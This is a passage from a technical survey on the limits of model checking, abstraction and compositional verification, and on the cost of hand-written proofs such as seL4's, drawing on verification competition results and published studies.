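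The requirement also exposed many errors. When the organisers tested the checkers on random circuits before the 2024 competition, every checker produced invalid certificates. Developers fixed many of the bugs, but 44 of the 1,536 certificates in the competition were still wrong. Eight of those were counterexamples for circuits that other checkers had proved safe. In 2025, 32 of 1,825 certificates in the single-bit tracks were wrong. These programs are complicated enough that their answers deserve some suspicion when they come without a certificate, even though model checking is sound in theory.

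Certificates are less developed for liveness properties. *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025* (Biere, Froleyks and Preiner, 2025) made certificates mandatory for liveness violations but optional for liveness proofs.

### Results on software and concurrent systems

*Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) describes the largest comparison of automatic software verifiers. Each of its 36,402 C tasks pairs a program with a property, such as "this error function is never called". A verifier had 15 gigabytes of memory and 15 minutes of total processor time, about a sixty-fourth of what the hardware competition allowed. It earned two points for a correct proof and one for a correctly found bug, and lost 16 for a false alarm and 32 for a wrong proof.

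| Category | Winner | Tasks solved | False alarms | Wrong proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error function never called | CPAchecker | 8,053 of 14,375 (56%) | 2 | 0 |
| Memory safety | Symbiotic | 3,834 of 4,145 (92%) | 0 | 2 |
| Concurrent programs | Deagle | 2,513 of 3,124 (80%) | 1 | 3 |
| No arithmetic overflow | UParalizer | 6,700 of 8,218 (82%) | 0 | 0 |
| Program always stops | PROTON | 1,780 of 2,146 (83%) | 1 | 0 |
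| Software systems | Mopsa | 1,920 of 4,394 (44%) | 0 | 0 |

The software-systems category is the most relevant to scale because it draws on real code, such as Linux device drivers and an Intel security module. It also has the lowest share of solved tasks. Time limits and the mix of properties in the tasks explain part of the gap, so it doesn't measure the effect of program size alone.

The certificate requirement also lowers some scores. In the first category, the verifier ESBMC-kind gave another 2,456 correct answers that earned no points because no independent tool could confirm the required certificates. The competition has no usable certificate format for proofs about many programs with arrays, floating-point numbers or complicated memory structures, so it accepts those proofs without certificates.

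The Model Checking Contest uses Petri nets, which are models of concurrent systems in which tokens move between places. The 2026 edition had 1,953 versions of 147 models, and tools had 16 gigabytes of memory and a limit of 30 or 60 minutes. *Model Checking Contest, Results for 2026* (Kordon, Dal Zilio and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tools together found 79% of the requested values. TY, a new entrant built with the help of generative AI, got about 45,000 right among the answers that the organisers used to measure reliability, compared with more than 180,000 for each of the two leading tools.

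### Better algorithms or faster machines

The share of solved tasks can't show progress from one year to the next, because the tasks change. Running old and new tools on the same tasks and computers gives a fairer comparison.

Froleyks and colleagues compared rIC3, which won the hardware competition in 2024, with ABC, which won in 2020, on the computers from 2020. On the 2020 tasks, rIC3 solved 36 more than ABC and was faster on 247 of the 256 that both solved. Since ABC solved at least those 256, rIC3 solved at most 14% more. The 2025 organisers ran the 2020 version of ABC again, and it solved 255 tasks, compared with 274 for rIC3.

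Su and colleagues, who develop rIC3, compared IC3 programs on 840 tasks from three competitions, running each program on one processor thread. Their rIC3 solved 606 tasks, and Bradley's reference version, which has not been updated in years, solved 486. With an older general-purpose SAT solver in place of its specialised one, rIC3 solved 564. Much of the improvement therefore comes from handling millions of small queries faster, and the basic algorithm is the same.

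Faster machines seem to matter less than better model checkers. Su and colleagues ran several competition entries on the 319 tasks from 2024, using a 2.4-gigahertz processor. The competition used a newer 4.5-gigahertz processor with the same number of cores and the same time limit. On the faster machine, rIC3 solved 248 tasks instead of 245, Pono 160 instead of 156, and Pavy 217 instead of 202, while AVR solved 180 instead of 181. The versions may not have been identical, but the small differences fit the theory that extra speed helps little when the work grows exponentially. On the slower machine, switching from ABC to rIC3 gained 19 tasks.

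Progress on software is harder to see. SV-COMP reran older tools that no longer have active developers, and one of them, VeriAbsL, scored 14,404 points in the first category, compared with 12,866 for the official winner. The comparison slightly favours older tools because they can still use a certificate format that active competitors can't, but it shows no sign of a recent leap.

The Petri net contest's organisers summed up 2026 as "Evolution, not revolution". On the answers used to measure reliability, a combination of the 2025 winners got 186,751 right, and a combination of all the 2026 tools got 186,724. This count omits most answers that only one tool found, so it could miss some progress on the hardest tasks.

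### How engineers cope

Processor designers use symbolic tools, and *The changing role of finite-state model checking* describes some at a 2025 conference who found the idea of listing states one by one laughable. Many software engineers still check designs this way, often with TLA⁺, Leslie Lamport's language for describing the design of concurrent systems. They accept the method's limits because they can understand the tool. If a check takes too long, an engineer can estimate the number of states and shrink the model, for example by simulating three machines instead of five or by capping a counter.

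Checking a small model catches many design errors, but it doesn't prove that larger models are free of them. If the warehouse had one-way lanes that formed a loop of four cells, four robots could fill the loop, and none could ever move because each would be waiting for the next cell to become free. Three robots would always leave a gap, so a complete check of the three-robot model would find no deadlock.

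Engineers can check a program against its TLA⁺ model by recording what the program does and seeing whether the model allows it, or by using the model to generate tests. The essay describes both methods as very laborious and names only two systems, FoundationDB and TigerBeetle, whose developers planned for this kind of testing from the start. It roughly estimates that model checking used to provide 80% of the confidence of a full proof for 20% of the effort, but the author expects AI-written proofs to change that tradeoff.

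Symbolic tools can handle far larger models but are less predictable. The essay describes "performance cliffs", where a small change to a formula turns a check that took less than a second into one that doesn't finish in time. The warehouse decision diagrams show how this can happen, since describing the same positions differently changed their size from over a trillion nodes to about a million. SAT solvers have a similar weakness because they guess which variable to try next, and a small change can make the search much longer.

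Developers run many methods at once because the methods fail on different tasks. The competition version of rIC3 uses 11 threads for different variants of IC3, four for bounded model checking and one for k-induction. When Su and colleagues let IC3 refer to internal wires, it solved 42 fewer of the 840 tasks overall, but it solved 12 that no other variant they tried could solve. It is therefore hard to predict from a new design's size whether any tool will finish.

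### What the benchmarks leave out

The organisers choose tasks that separate good tools from bad ones. For the 2025 hardware competition, they started with a pool of 20,532 tasks, removed 5,412 that every participant could solve within ten seconds, and then limited how many could come from any one source. The winning share of 83% is therefore a poor guide to the fraction of real circuits a company could verify. Removing easy tasks makes the tools look worse than they are in everyday use. But researchers have little reason to submit systems too large for any tool to begin analysing, and companies keep most of their designs secret.

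Developers can also tune their tools to known tasks. SV-COMP's tasks are public, and teams can submit improved versions repeatedly before the final run. The Model Checking Contest counters this with surprise models that developers haven't seen, weighted heavily enough to make up about a third of the score. But the five surprise models in 2026 are a small sample of the systems people might want to verify.

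None of the competitions increases the size of one system step by step while keeping everything else the same, so their results don't show how difficulty changes with size. One contest included both a Petri net with four places and one with 130,004, but the number of places alone doesn't determine which is harder. Each task also comes with a finished model or program and a precise property, and SV-COMP's tasks include the expected answer. The scores therefore don't measure the work of building a faithful model or deciding what to prove.

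## Abstraction and composition put to the test

If a model is too large to check, engineers can try removing detail from it (abstraction) or splitting the system into components and checking each one separately (composition). Either can turn an infeasible search into a short one, but a person or an algorithm first has to find which details to remove or where to split the system.

### Proving a property of a simpler model

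An abstraction sorts the states of the original model into groups and treats each group as a single abstract state. Let h(s) be the group that contains state s. The abstract model follows three rules:

- If s is a starting state, so is h(s).
- If a step leads from s to s′, a step leads from h(s) to h(s′).
- If s violates the specification, h(s) counts as a violation.

If the original model has a counterexample s₀, …, sₙ, then by these rules h(s₀), …, h(sₙ) is a counterexample in the abstract model. So if a search of the abstract model finds no counterexample, the safety property holds for both models.

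An abstract run, however, may not correspond to any run of the original model. The abstract model may have a step from group X to group Y because the original can enter Y at one state, and a step from Y to Z because the original can leave Y from a different state. The original may then have no run that corresponds to X, Y, Z. If such an abstract run ends in a violation, the counterexample is spurious, or a false alarm.

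In 2000, Clarke and four colleagues published a method for handling false alarms called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. The checker starts with a coarse abstraction and tries to replay any counterexample it finds in the original model. If the replay succeeds, the bug is real. Otherwise, the checker splits the group of states where the replay got stuck and searches again.

Suppose two robots share the ten-by-ten warehouse. Robot A may use rows 1 to 4 and the left half of row 5, which makes 45 cells. Robot B may use the right half of row 5 and rows 6 to 10, which makes 55 cells. The original model has 45 × 55 = 2,475 combinations of positions, and the refinement loop gets by with far fewer:

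1. It starts with ten zones, one for each row, and records only which zone each robot is in. A can be in five zones and B in six, so there are 30 combinations.
2. The search finds a run in which A drives from row 1 to row 5 and B from row 10 to row 5. This counts as a violation, because two robots in the same row could be in the same cell.
3. The checker replays the run with real cells. A can only reach the left half of row 5 and B only the right half, so the collision is false.
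4. The checker splits row 5 into two halves and leaves the other nine rows alone. Now the robots are never in the same zone, and a search of 30 combinations proves that they never collide.

Zones work here because the robots have separate territories. If either robot may enter any empty cell, both can be in the same zone, and the false alarms stop only when the zones have been split into single cells. A much better abstraction records only whether A and B are in the same cell. They start in different cells and no step changes that, so the abstract model has one reachable state. But this abstraction is the invariant from the warehouse proof in another form, and finding it takes the same insight.

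### Device drivers

Microsoft's SLAM applies the refinement loop to C programs. It replaces the program with a simpler one that has the same branches, loops and function calls, but whose variables are all true-or-false facts about the original. Suppose a driver takes a lock if a certain flag is set, and later releases it if the same flag is set. An abstraction that records only whether the driver holds the lock includes a false run, in which the flag is set the first time and clear the second. SLAM removes this run by adding a variable that records whether the flag is set.

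SLAM became the engine of the Static Driver Verifier, which Microsoft shipped to Windows driver developers. The verifier combines a driver's source code with a model of the operating system and checks the driver against dozens of rules about how drivers may call Windows. With the first version of SLAM, the verifier's false-alarm rate was 25.7% on one large class of drivers. Microsoft (2016) reports a rate below 4% on real drivers for the version that came with Windows 7. That was low enough for Microsoft to make the check compulsory for the drivers in Windows 7 itself.

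Rules like "never take a lock you already hold" suit this method because they usually depend on only a few facts about the driver. Microsoft's experts also wrote the rules and the operating-system model just once, for use with thousands of drivers. Passing the check doesn't show that a printer driver prints the right page. The refinement loop also doesn't always finish, since it can keep adding facts until it runs out of time. In Windows 8.1, Microsoft replaced SLAM with Corral, a solver-based tool that follows loops only to a limited depth.

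### Flight-control software

Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed in the 1970s, runs a program on descriptions of many values at once. The simplest description is an interval. If x is between 0 and 10, then x + 1 is between 1 and 11, and one calculation covers every case. Suppose the program then sets y equal to x and divides by x − y + 1. The divisor is always 1, but an analyser that tracks only intervals calculates that it is between −9 and 11, and warns of a possible division by zero. To avoid this false alarm, the analyser needs a second kind of description that records that x and y are equal.

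Astrée is an analyser of this kind for C programs. It looks for run-time errors such as division by zero and access outside an array. *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, from the École normale supérieure in Paris, describes it as always sound, meaning that it reports every possible error of these kinds, though it sometimes reports impossible ones too. Its developers first reached zero false alarms on the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340, a program of about 132,000 lines, and Astrée proved that no run-time error can happen in it. This proof does not show that the software steers the aircraft correctly.

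That result took years of fitting the tool to the code. According to Mauborgne's *ASTRÉE*, the project started informally in December 2001 and first worked on 10,000 lines of avionics code, automatically generated from diagrams. Critical software of this sort follows restrictive rules and has very few bugs, both of which help the analyser. Delmas and Souyris, two Airbus engineers, explain that the developers first design the analyser for a family of programs, and the users then tune it for each program. Their *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* explains that Airbus must eliminate even the few false alarms that remain at first.

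The method has had more trouble with concurrent programs. A later version, AstréeA, targets avionics software whose tasks run concurrently under a real-time operating system. Airbus supplied an example with 1.6 million lines, about 12 times as many as in the A340 program. According to ANR, the French agency that funded the project, AstréeA could analyse all of it after four years of work, but with many alarms. Because of those alarms, the analysis did not prove that the code was free of run-time errors.

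### Checking one component at a time

Assume-guarantee reasoning splits a system into components, say M₁ and M₂, and looks for an assumption A that connects them. To prove a property P of the whole system, it's enough to prove two things:

1. M₁ satisfies P in every environment that satisfies A.
2. M₂ satisfies A.

If each component has a million states, the whole system may have 10¹². With an assumption that needs only ten states, each of the two checks covers at most about ten million combinations, not counting any states needed to track P. The saving disappears if the assumption has to be almost as complicated as M₂.

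Programmers reason in a similar way about functions. *FM-Agent* (2026) describes this with Hoare triples, a notation from 1969, in which {x > 0} y := x + 1 {y > 1} means that if x is positive before the command, y exceeds 1 afterwards. The two conditions form a function's contract. The caller must ensure that the first holds and may then rely on the second. Each function needs only one proof against its own contract, but someone has to write a contract for every function, which *FM-Agent* identifies as an obstacle in large systems.

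In the warehouse, a table can track the reservations described earlier, and each robot enters only cells it has reserved. To check one robot's program, the model checker replaces the table and the nine other robots with the assumption that the table answers each request with yes or no and that no other robot enters a cell this one occupies or has reserved. The search then covers at most 500 states of one robot instead of about 10²⁷ for all ten. If the robots run the same program, one check covers them all. A separate check covers the table.

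The assumption about the other robots can make the proof circular. Suppose a robot swerves into any neighbouring cell, reserved or not, when another robot enters a cell that the first one holds. Robots A and B then each follow the reservation rule only if the other does. The proof is still valid if a robot swerves only after another has broken the rule. No robot can then be the first to break it, so none ever does. But if robots can react to each other within a single step, two could break the rule at the same time, each in response to the other.

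The wording of the contract also matters. "If the others always follow the rule, so do I" is too weak. If A breaks the rule at step 5 and B breaks it at step 6, both have still kept their contracts, because each promised to follow the rule only if the other always did. Abadi and Lamport, in *Conjoining Specifications*, correct this by requiring each guarantee to hold at least one step longer than its assumption. Liveness needs even more care. If two robots each promise to move eventually, provided the other does, both can wait forever without breaking their promises.

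### Does splitting the system help?

Model-checking researchers hoped that assume-guarantee reasoning would overcome state explosion. Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani tried it on large problems in *You assume, we guarantee* (1998) and found that success depended critically on suitable abstractions of the components. Experts built these by hand, so it was hard to tell whether a good result was due to the method or to the expert.

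In 2003 Jamieson Cobleigh, Dimitra Giannakopoulou and Corina Păsăreanu automated the search for assumptions. A learning algorithm proposes an assumption, and a model checker tests whether M₁ satisfies the property under it. If it doesn't, the algorithm makes the assumption stricter. Once M₁ passes, the checker tests whether M₂ satisfies the assumption. If M₂ fails, the checker replays the behaviour that violated the assumption with M₁, which shows either that the system has a real bug or that the assumption was too strict.

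In *Breaking up is hard to do*, Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke (2008) compared assume-guarantee reasoning with checking the whole system at once. Using two verifiers, FLAVERS and LTSA, they tried every way of dividing each system into two parts. They then added more copies of repeated tasks to see how large a system each approach could handle. They called the results discouraging because assume-guarantee reasoning could handle larger systems than checking the whole system in only a few cases, and those systems were only a few sizes larger.

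The experiment favoured decomposition by searching through the possible ways to divide a system in two. A system with ten components has 511, and few engineers would try them all. But the experiment also put decomposition at a disadvantage, because it allowed only two parts and relied on an algorithm to find the assumptions, where a designer might have known a simple one. The systems were research examples, such as a self-service petrol station with varying numbers of customers.

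Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2008), in *Learning to divide and conquer*, give a more favourable account of earlier work in the same study. That work covered four properties of the petrol station and nine of Chiron, a user-interface system in which a dispatcher notifies components called artists of events. They report that, for most of these properties, the learning method performed better than checking the whole system and needed an assumption with only one state. The two accounts can both be right, because a method that saves memory on a system of one size doesn't necessarily make a much larger system checkable. If each extra customer multiplies the number of states by four, a method that uses a tenth of the memory can handle fewer than two more customers.

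For their own experiments, Păsăreanu and colleagues deliberately chose some of the harder properties. They also improved the method so that assumptions mention as few kinds of interaction as possible. Each run had at most 30 minutes and one gigabyte of memory. These are the results for the largest systems, with one component split off at a time:

| System | Checked in parts | Checked whole |
|---|---|---|
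| Mars rover resource manager, 5 users | 35 s, 19 MB | 28 s, 14 MB |
| Mars rover resource manager, 6 users | 92 s, 47 MB | Ran out of memory |
| Petrol station, 5 customers | 47 s, 5 MB | 0.8 s, 6 MB |
| Chiron, first property, 5 artists | 6.6 s, 8 MB | 1.2 s, 13 MB |
| Chiron, second property, 5 artists | Did not finish | 1.5 s, 16 MB |

Decomposition allowed one check that was otherwise impossible, but it was slower than checking the whole system on every task that both approaches finished. A different rule for combining the components settled the second Chiron property in 58 seconds. Even so, a user who didn't know which rule to choose would have done better to start by checking the whole system.

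The split can also be automatic. Nam and Alur, in *Learning-based Symbolic Assume-guarantee Reasoning with Automatic Decomposition*, divided models with around 100 variables so that the parts shared as few variables as possible. In some cases this cut time or memory by a factor of 100 or 1,000 compared with a leading symbolic model checker, but in others the assumptions grew so large that the method performed badly.

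### A more successful way to split

*Recomposition* (Dardik, Porter and Kang, 2024) provides the best counterevidence. Its tool breaks a TLA⁺ model into small components, then regroups them because the small components can be harder to check than the whole model. It also skips components that turn out to be irrelevant to the property being checked. On 33 models, mostly of distributed protocols, the tool verified 32 within ten minutes each, while TLC, the standard TLA⁺ model checker, verified 24. Both used four processor threads.

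However, one of the tool's four threads ran TLC on the whole model, and that thread finished first on 18 of the 32. Decomposition still accounts for all eight additional successes, and it helped most when a model split into many components. When Dardik and colleagues chose the groups by hand, their tool beat TLC on every model with at least four components.

Their figures for one protocol, in which a manager and several machines must agree on whether to commit a transaction, also show how far the advantage extends. With nine machines, TLC examined 10.3 million states, while the largest search in the hand-grouped version examined about 145,000, a factor of 71 fewer. With ten machines, TLC ran out of time, and the largest hand-grouped search grew 3.3 times, to about 482,000 states. If it kept growing at that rate, it would pass 10.3 million states at 13 machines. The saving would therefore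 allow only three or four more machines, which agrees well with "a few sizes larger".

A proof that doesn't depend on the number of machines avoids this growth. Dardik and colleagues suggested combining their method with invariants, and *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) describes how to search for them one component at a time.

### Systems with learned components

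A contract can sometimes make it unnecessary to verify a neural network. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car's emergency brake that uses the median of three estimates of the distance to the car in front. The estimates come from a radar, a laser and a neural network that interprets camera pictures. The median of three numbers always lies between any two of them, so if the radar and laser readings are both correct to within a metre, the median is too, however wrong the network's estimate is.

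The manufacturers guarantee the radar only for cars of a certain width and the laser only when there is no rain or snow. Outside those conditions, Vin and colleagues test the system in simulation and bound the probability that it fails. They combine these bounds with proofs in Lean and the manufacturers' guarantees, which they assume are true. For the brake and a drone, this method gave stronger probabilistic guarantees than simulating the whole system with the same amount of computation. But the result is exhaustive only where the proofs apply, and those proofs hold whatever the network does.

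Where the network does matter, researchers have mostly changed what they divide into parts or what they guarantee. *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications* (2026) treats the AI system as a black box and divides its surroundings in space and time, for instance by testing separate stretches of a drive. It estimates probabilities from simulations. According to the paper, classic compositional verification isn't directly applicable to this kind of testing.

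*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, 2023) divides the task into sub-tasks instead. The method trains a network for each one, along with a certificate that bounds the network's probability of failure, and then joins the networks into one controller. A prototype worked in a simulated environment with nine rooms. Such guarantees weaken as tasks get longer. If each of nine stages succeeds with 99% probability, the guarantee for the whole task is only about 91%.

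*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes that contracts could also reduce the work that follows retraining, because engineers shouldn't have to verify a whole system again if an updated network still meets its old contract. It warns, however, that a contract is insufficient if the two components it connects interpret a signal differently. In the warehouse, the controller may treat "empty" as meaning that a cell contains nothing, while the network has learned to output "empty" whenever it detects no robot. Both can meet the contract under their own interpretations, and the robot can still hit a person. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) likewise calls for compositional methods, but lists finding useful abstractions, and even defining the properties, among the challenges for systems that learn.

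### What makes a system decomposable

Decomposition works well when components affect each other through a narrow interface. The warehouse table, for example, only has to return yes or no. Nam and Alur point out that the number of possible signals between components grows exponentially with the number of variables they share, so 20 shared true-or-false variables allow about a million signals. The receiving component's assumption about those signals must also have a short description, or it becomes as complicated as the component it replaces.

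In a 1994 paper listed in *Publications of George Avrunin*, Avrunin and James Corbett wrote that a group of highly coupled processes may not divide into components that are both small enough to search and simple in their interfaces. Standard methods then fail, however the engineer divides the group.

The property also has to be local, meaning that it follows from facts about individual components and their immediate neighbours. Collision avoidance is local because the reservation rule ensures it one cell at a time. Freedom from deadlock is not local, because four robots in the one-way loop can all obey the reservation rule and still block each other forever. To prove that this never happens, engineers need a fact about the whole loop, such as that one of its cells is always free.

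Engineers can design both features into a system before writing any code, which is probably the most useful lesson for agents. For example, if a small wrapper checks every move a learned planner proposes, engineers can replace the planner without repeating the proof. Both features are much harder to achieve inside the planner, because training adjusts all its layers together, thousands of numbers may pass from one layer to the next, and nobody has specified what conditions those numbers must meet.

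Agents that communicate in ordinary language also have very wide interfaces. A message of 100 characters, at eight bits each, has 2⁸⁰⁰ or about 10²⁴⁰ possible values, and any part of it may change what the recipient does. Engineers can narrow the interface by allowing only commands from a fixed list. That works for a warehouse robot, which needs only a few commands, but an email assistant has to read and write free text. A filter could guarantee that the assistant writes only to approved addresses, but whether a reply reveals a secret depends on the entire message and on what the recipient already knows.

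## What hand-made proofs of real software have cost

People have written proofs by hand for programs that are too large or too tightly connected for automatic search, even after engineers simplify them or split them into parts. They write these proofs in systems such as Isabelle and Coq, which can fill in some of the easy steps. A proof can cover a state space of any size, so the main resource it requires is human labour. A few large projects recorded how much labour they needed.

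### seL4, layer by layer

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls the hardware directly and keeps programs out of each other's memory. A team at the Australian research centre NICTA wrote it in about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, and described it at three levels:

- The abstract specification covers what each operation does. For scheduling, the kernel may pick any program thread that is ready to run, or an idle thread.
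- The executable specification covers how the kernel does it. The kernel now goes through one queue per priority level, starting with the highest, until it finds a thread that is ready.
- The C code does the same with pointers and arrays.

The team proved that each level refines the one above it, meaning the lower level never does anything the upper level doesn't allow. As with the abstract models described earlier, they did this by showing that every step of the lower level matches a step of the upper one, so every run of the lower level matches a run of the upper one.

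The proof implies that the seL4 kernel never crashes, never follows an invalid pointer and always finishes a call, even if the programs running on it are malicious. In 2009 the team still had to assume that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and about 1,200 lines of start-up code were correct. According to seL4's own history, the team removed the last "sorry", Isabelle's marker for a missing proof, on 29 July 2009.

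Most of the team's work went into proving more than 150 invariants. Many of them are needed because of one operation, deleting an object so that the kernel can reuse its memory. Deletion is safe only if no reference to the old object remains in the system, but searching all of memory would be too slow. The kernel makes a quick local check instead, and proving that this check is enough requires a long chain of invariants. Every other kernel operation must preserve those invariants too.

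The team also designed the kernel to make the proof easier. It handles one call at a time and checks for interrupts only at a few chosen points. The C code has no "goto" statements and no calls through function pointers.

### What the published figures count

Published sizes for the seL4 proof differ by more than a factor of ten, mostly because they count different things:

| Lines of proof | What they cover |
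|---|---|
| 55,000 | The C code refines the executable specification |
| 110,000 | The executable specification refines the abstract one |
| 165,000 | Both of these proofs |
| 200,000 | Both proofs, plus libraries, frameworks and automatically generated proofs |
| Over 600,000 | All seL4 proofs by 2017, including later security proofs |

*Experience Report* (Klein, Derrin and Elphinstone, 2009) gives another figure, "more than 150,000". Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the kernel, describes all 200,000 lines as manually written. Gernot Heiser, a member of the team, corrects this in the microkerneldude blog post *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), putting the handwritten part at 165,000.

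The effort figures vary for the same reason. The proofs specific to seL4 took 11 person-years, about eight for the upper refinement step and just under three for the lower one. Reusable tools and libraries took another nine. Adding design, programming, documentation and exploratory work brings the total to about 25. The team expected a similar kernel to need only six person-years of proof, because the tools now existed.

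NICTA (2009) put the cost at $6 million, compared with $87 million for certifying a kernel of this size to a high level of the Common Criteria, an international security standard. The $87 million figure comes from an industry rule of thumb of $10,000 per line. But Klein, Andronick and colleagues estimate in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* that verified software costs about five times as much as good embedded software without a proof.

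The proof uncovered 144 defects in the C code that testing had missed, in addition to 16 already found through student projects and work on a version for another processor. Most were simple mistakes such as typos or misreadings of the specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. NICTA's slides list roughly 150 more bugs in the design and 150 in the specification.

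### Other verified systems

Several other projects have proved comparable results about real software. CertiKOS is a kernel whose proof covers several processor cores running at once. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code does what the source program specifies. IronFleet is a pair of distributed systems from Microsoft Research, one that keeps copies of a service in agreement and one that stores data. HACL* is a cryptography library, parts of which Firefox uses. Heiser also gives figures for two operating-system projects written in Rust and verified with the tool Verus, but he doesn't name them because he is criticising the paper that compared them.

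Sizes in the table are in thousands of lines, and a dash means that no comparable effort figure is available here.

| System | Proof tool | Code | Specification | Proof | Proof-to-code ratio | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Isabelle | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | 19 | 11 |
| CertiKOS | Coq | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 15 | – |
| CompCert (2009) | Coq | 5.9 | 4.2 | 32 | 5.4 | 3 |
| IronFleet | Dafny | 5.1 | 1.4 | 39 | 7.7 | 3.7 |
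| HACL* (2017) | F* | 7.2 | 0.8 | 23, including source code | 3.2 | – |
| First Verus system | Verus | 0.5 | 0.6 | 5 | 10 | – |
| Second Verus system | Verus | 4.6 | 2.3 | 11 | 2.3 | – |

All of these systems have fewer than 10,000 lines of code. Astrée analyzed 132,000 lines of Airbus software, but it proved only the absence of run-time errors, while these projects proved that the software meets its specification.

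Heiser thinks the ratios don't justify concluding that newer tools have greatly reduced the work of proof. His example is a function that sorts a list of numbers. A weak specification requires the output to have the right length, be in order and contain only numbers from the input. A function could meet this specification and still turn [1, 0, 1] into [0, 0, 1]. To exclude this error, the specification must also require each number to appear as often as it does in the input. The code of a correct sorting function stays the same, but the proof gets longer, so the ratio gets worse even though the result is more valuable.

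The ratio also depends on what counts as proof. IronFleet's developers reported 3.6 lines of proof per line of code, counting only the proofs about the implementation. Including the proofs about the underlying protocols raises the ratio to 7.7. For the second Verus system, the paper Heiser criticises gave a ratio of 7.5, while the updated sizes he got from its authors give 2.3.

Automation helps, though. In Dafny and Verus, a programmer adds conditions to the code, and a solver tries to prove that they hold. One IronFleet lemma covers ten possible actions and all their sub-cases in two lines because the solver checks them automatically. But the solver can take hours exploring irrelevant possibilities when too many definitions are visible, so the developers had to hide definitions and reveal them only where a proof needed them.

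Heiser suggests, with heavy caveats, that automated tools may cut proof length by a factor of five. In 2025 he saw almost no chance that these tools would soon handle anything as complex as seL4. Mugnier, Zhou and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experienced users of Dafny, one such tool, and reported that these tools remain rare in ordinary software development because they take so much effort to apply.

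### Does the cost grow with the square of the size?

Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification*, measured how proofs grow within a project. They analysed 15,018 lemmas from six Isabelle projects, with more than 215,000 lines of proof in total. Four were parts of the seL4 verification, and the other two covered a SAT solver and a model of Java with threads.

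They measured the size of a statement by the number of distinct definitions needed to write it, including the definitions those rely on. Proof size included the proofs of all the lemmas used from the same project. In every project, proof size grew roughly with the square of statement size.

For the invariants of seL4's abstract specification, the best fit in Matichuk (2018), in *Automation for Proof Engineering*, is approximately

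proof lines = 0.043x² − 4.4x + 100,

where x is the number of definitions. A statement with 500 definitions then needs about 8,700 lines, and one with 1,000 needs about 39,000. Doubling the statement makes the proof 4.5 times as long.

How well the curve fits depends on which definitions are counted. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 means that the curve explains none of the variation, the six projects scored between 0.15 and 0.85. The lowest score came from the confidentiality proof, where many lemmas mentioned large definitions that their proofs never used. Leaving these out raised the scores to between 0.69 and 0.94. But engineers can't tell which definitions are unnecessary until they have finished the proof, so they can't use the better measure to forecast how much work it will take.

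A good fit in one project is little help in predicting the next, since the coefficient of x² differed by a factor of nearly 700 between projects. The data points also overlap, because the size of a long proof includes the shorter proofs it uses. This could make the pattern look more regular than it is. Klein and colleagues describe a later study of about 200 entries in a public archive of Isabelle proofs. The quadratic pattern fitted only about 50 of them well, though software verification was especially common among those.

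A plausible reason for quadratic growth in software is that if a kernel has n features, and each needs an invariant that all the others must preserve, there are about n² combinations to check. Two other findings connect this to the effort of verifying whole systems. In seL4, the length of each operation's specification was roughly proportional to the length of its C code, and Staples, Jeffery and colleagues (2014) found that effort was roughly proportional to the length of the proof.

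Together, these relationships suggest that effort grows with the square of code size. Scaling up from seL4's 11 person-years gives about 1,100 person-years for a system ten times larger, and 11 million for one a thousand times larger, with 8.5 million lines. An agent that operates a computer relies on an operating system and a browser that are both larger than that. Nobody has tested the relationship at anything like this scale, so these numbers are only rough extrapolations.

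Modular design could greatly reduce the effort. If the system with ten times as much code consisted of ten independent parts, each as hard to verify as seL4, the total would be 110 person-years instead of 1,100, plus the work of specifying the interfaces and proving that the parts fit together. Heiser doubts that this would help with seL4, because almost everything in the kernel is connected to everything else. The quadratic estimate is therefore most relevant to tightly connected code.

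### What a change costs

A proof applies to one version of a program. During development, the seL4 team recorded what it took to repair the proof after different kinds of change:

| Change | Size of the change | Work on the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Local optimisations | Small | Low, roughly proportional to the change |
| A system call combining several existing ones | One day of design and programming | Less than a person-week |
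| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Altered 12% of the existing code and added 37% | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| Single-use permissions to reply to a message | Less than 5% of the code | About one person-year |

The reply permissions show that a small change can require a lot of proof work. The kernel had previously created and deleted permissions only under carefully restricted conditions, and many invariants depended on those restrictions. Now it had to create and delete them while sending messages, when some of the conditions the proof needed were false. The team therefore had to change old invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel. This took 17% as much effort as the original proof.

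Later experience shows that long-term upkeep is possible. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive formal verification of an OS microkernel*, describe keeping the proof current through almost a decade of changes. They knew of no other proof of this size that anyone had maintained this way. Verification also saves some work, because nobody has to fix implementation bugs in the verified code.

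### What lies outside the seL4 proofs

Since 2009, the team has proved that the kernel's machine code matches its C code, so the proofs no longer rely on the compiler being correct. It has also proved security properties, including that a program can't read or change another program's memory without permission. The team proved these properties for the short abstract specification, and the refinement proofs show that they also hold for the machine code.

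The confidentiality proof does not cover timing. Processors keep recently used data in a fast memory called a cache, so a program can sometimes learn about another program's activity by timing its own memory accesses. The model in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* has no clock and no caches, so a proof about it can't rule out such leaks. The model also leaves out the start-up process and describes hardware devices only in outline.

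Most device drivers run outside the kernel as ordinary programs. The kernel can stop a faulty driver from overwriting other programs, but it can't make the driver correct. In the warehouse, a motor driver could still send a robot the wrong speed.

The original proof also assumes a single processor core. The kernel often breaks an invariant for a few instructions, for instance while it relinks a list, and restores it before anything else can run. With several cores, another core could read the list before the kernel finishes relinking it. A proof for one core therefore doesn't automatically carry over to several, although people have verified a multicore kernel, CertiKOS.

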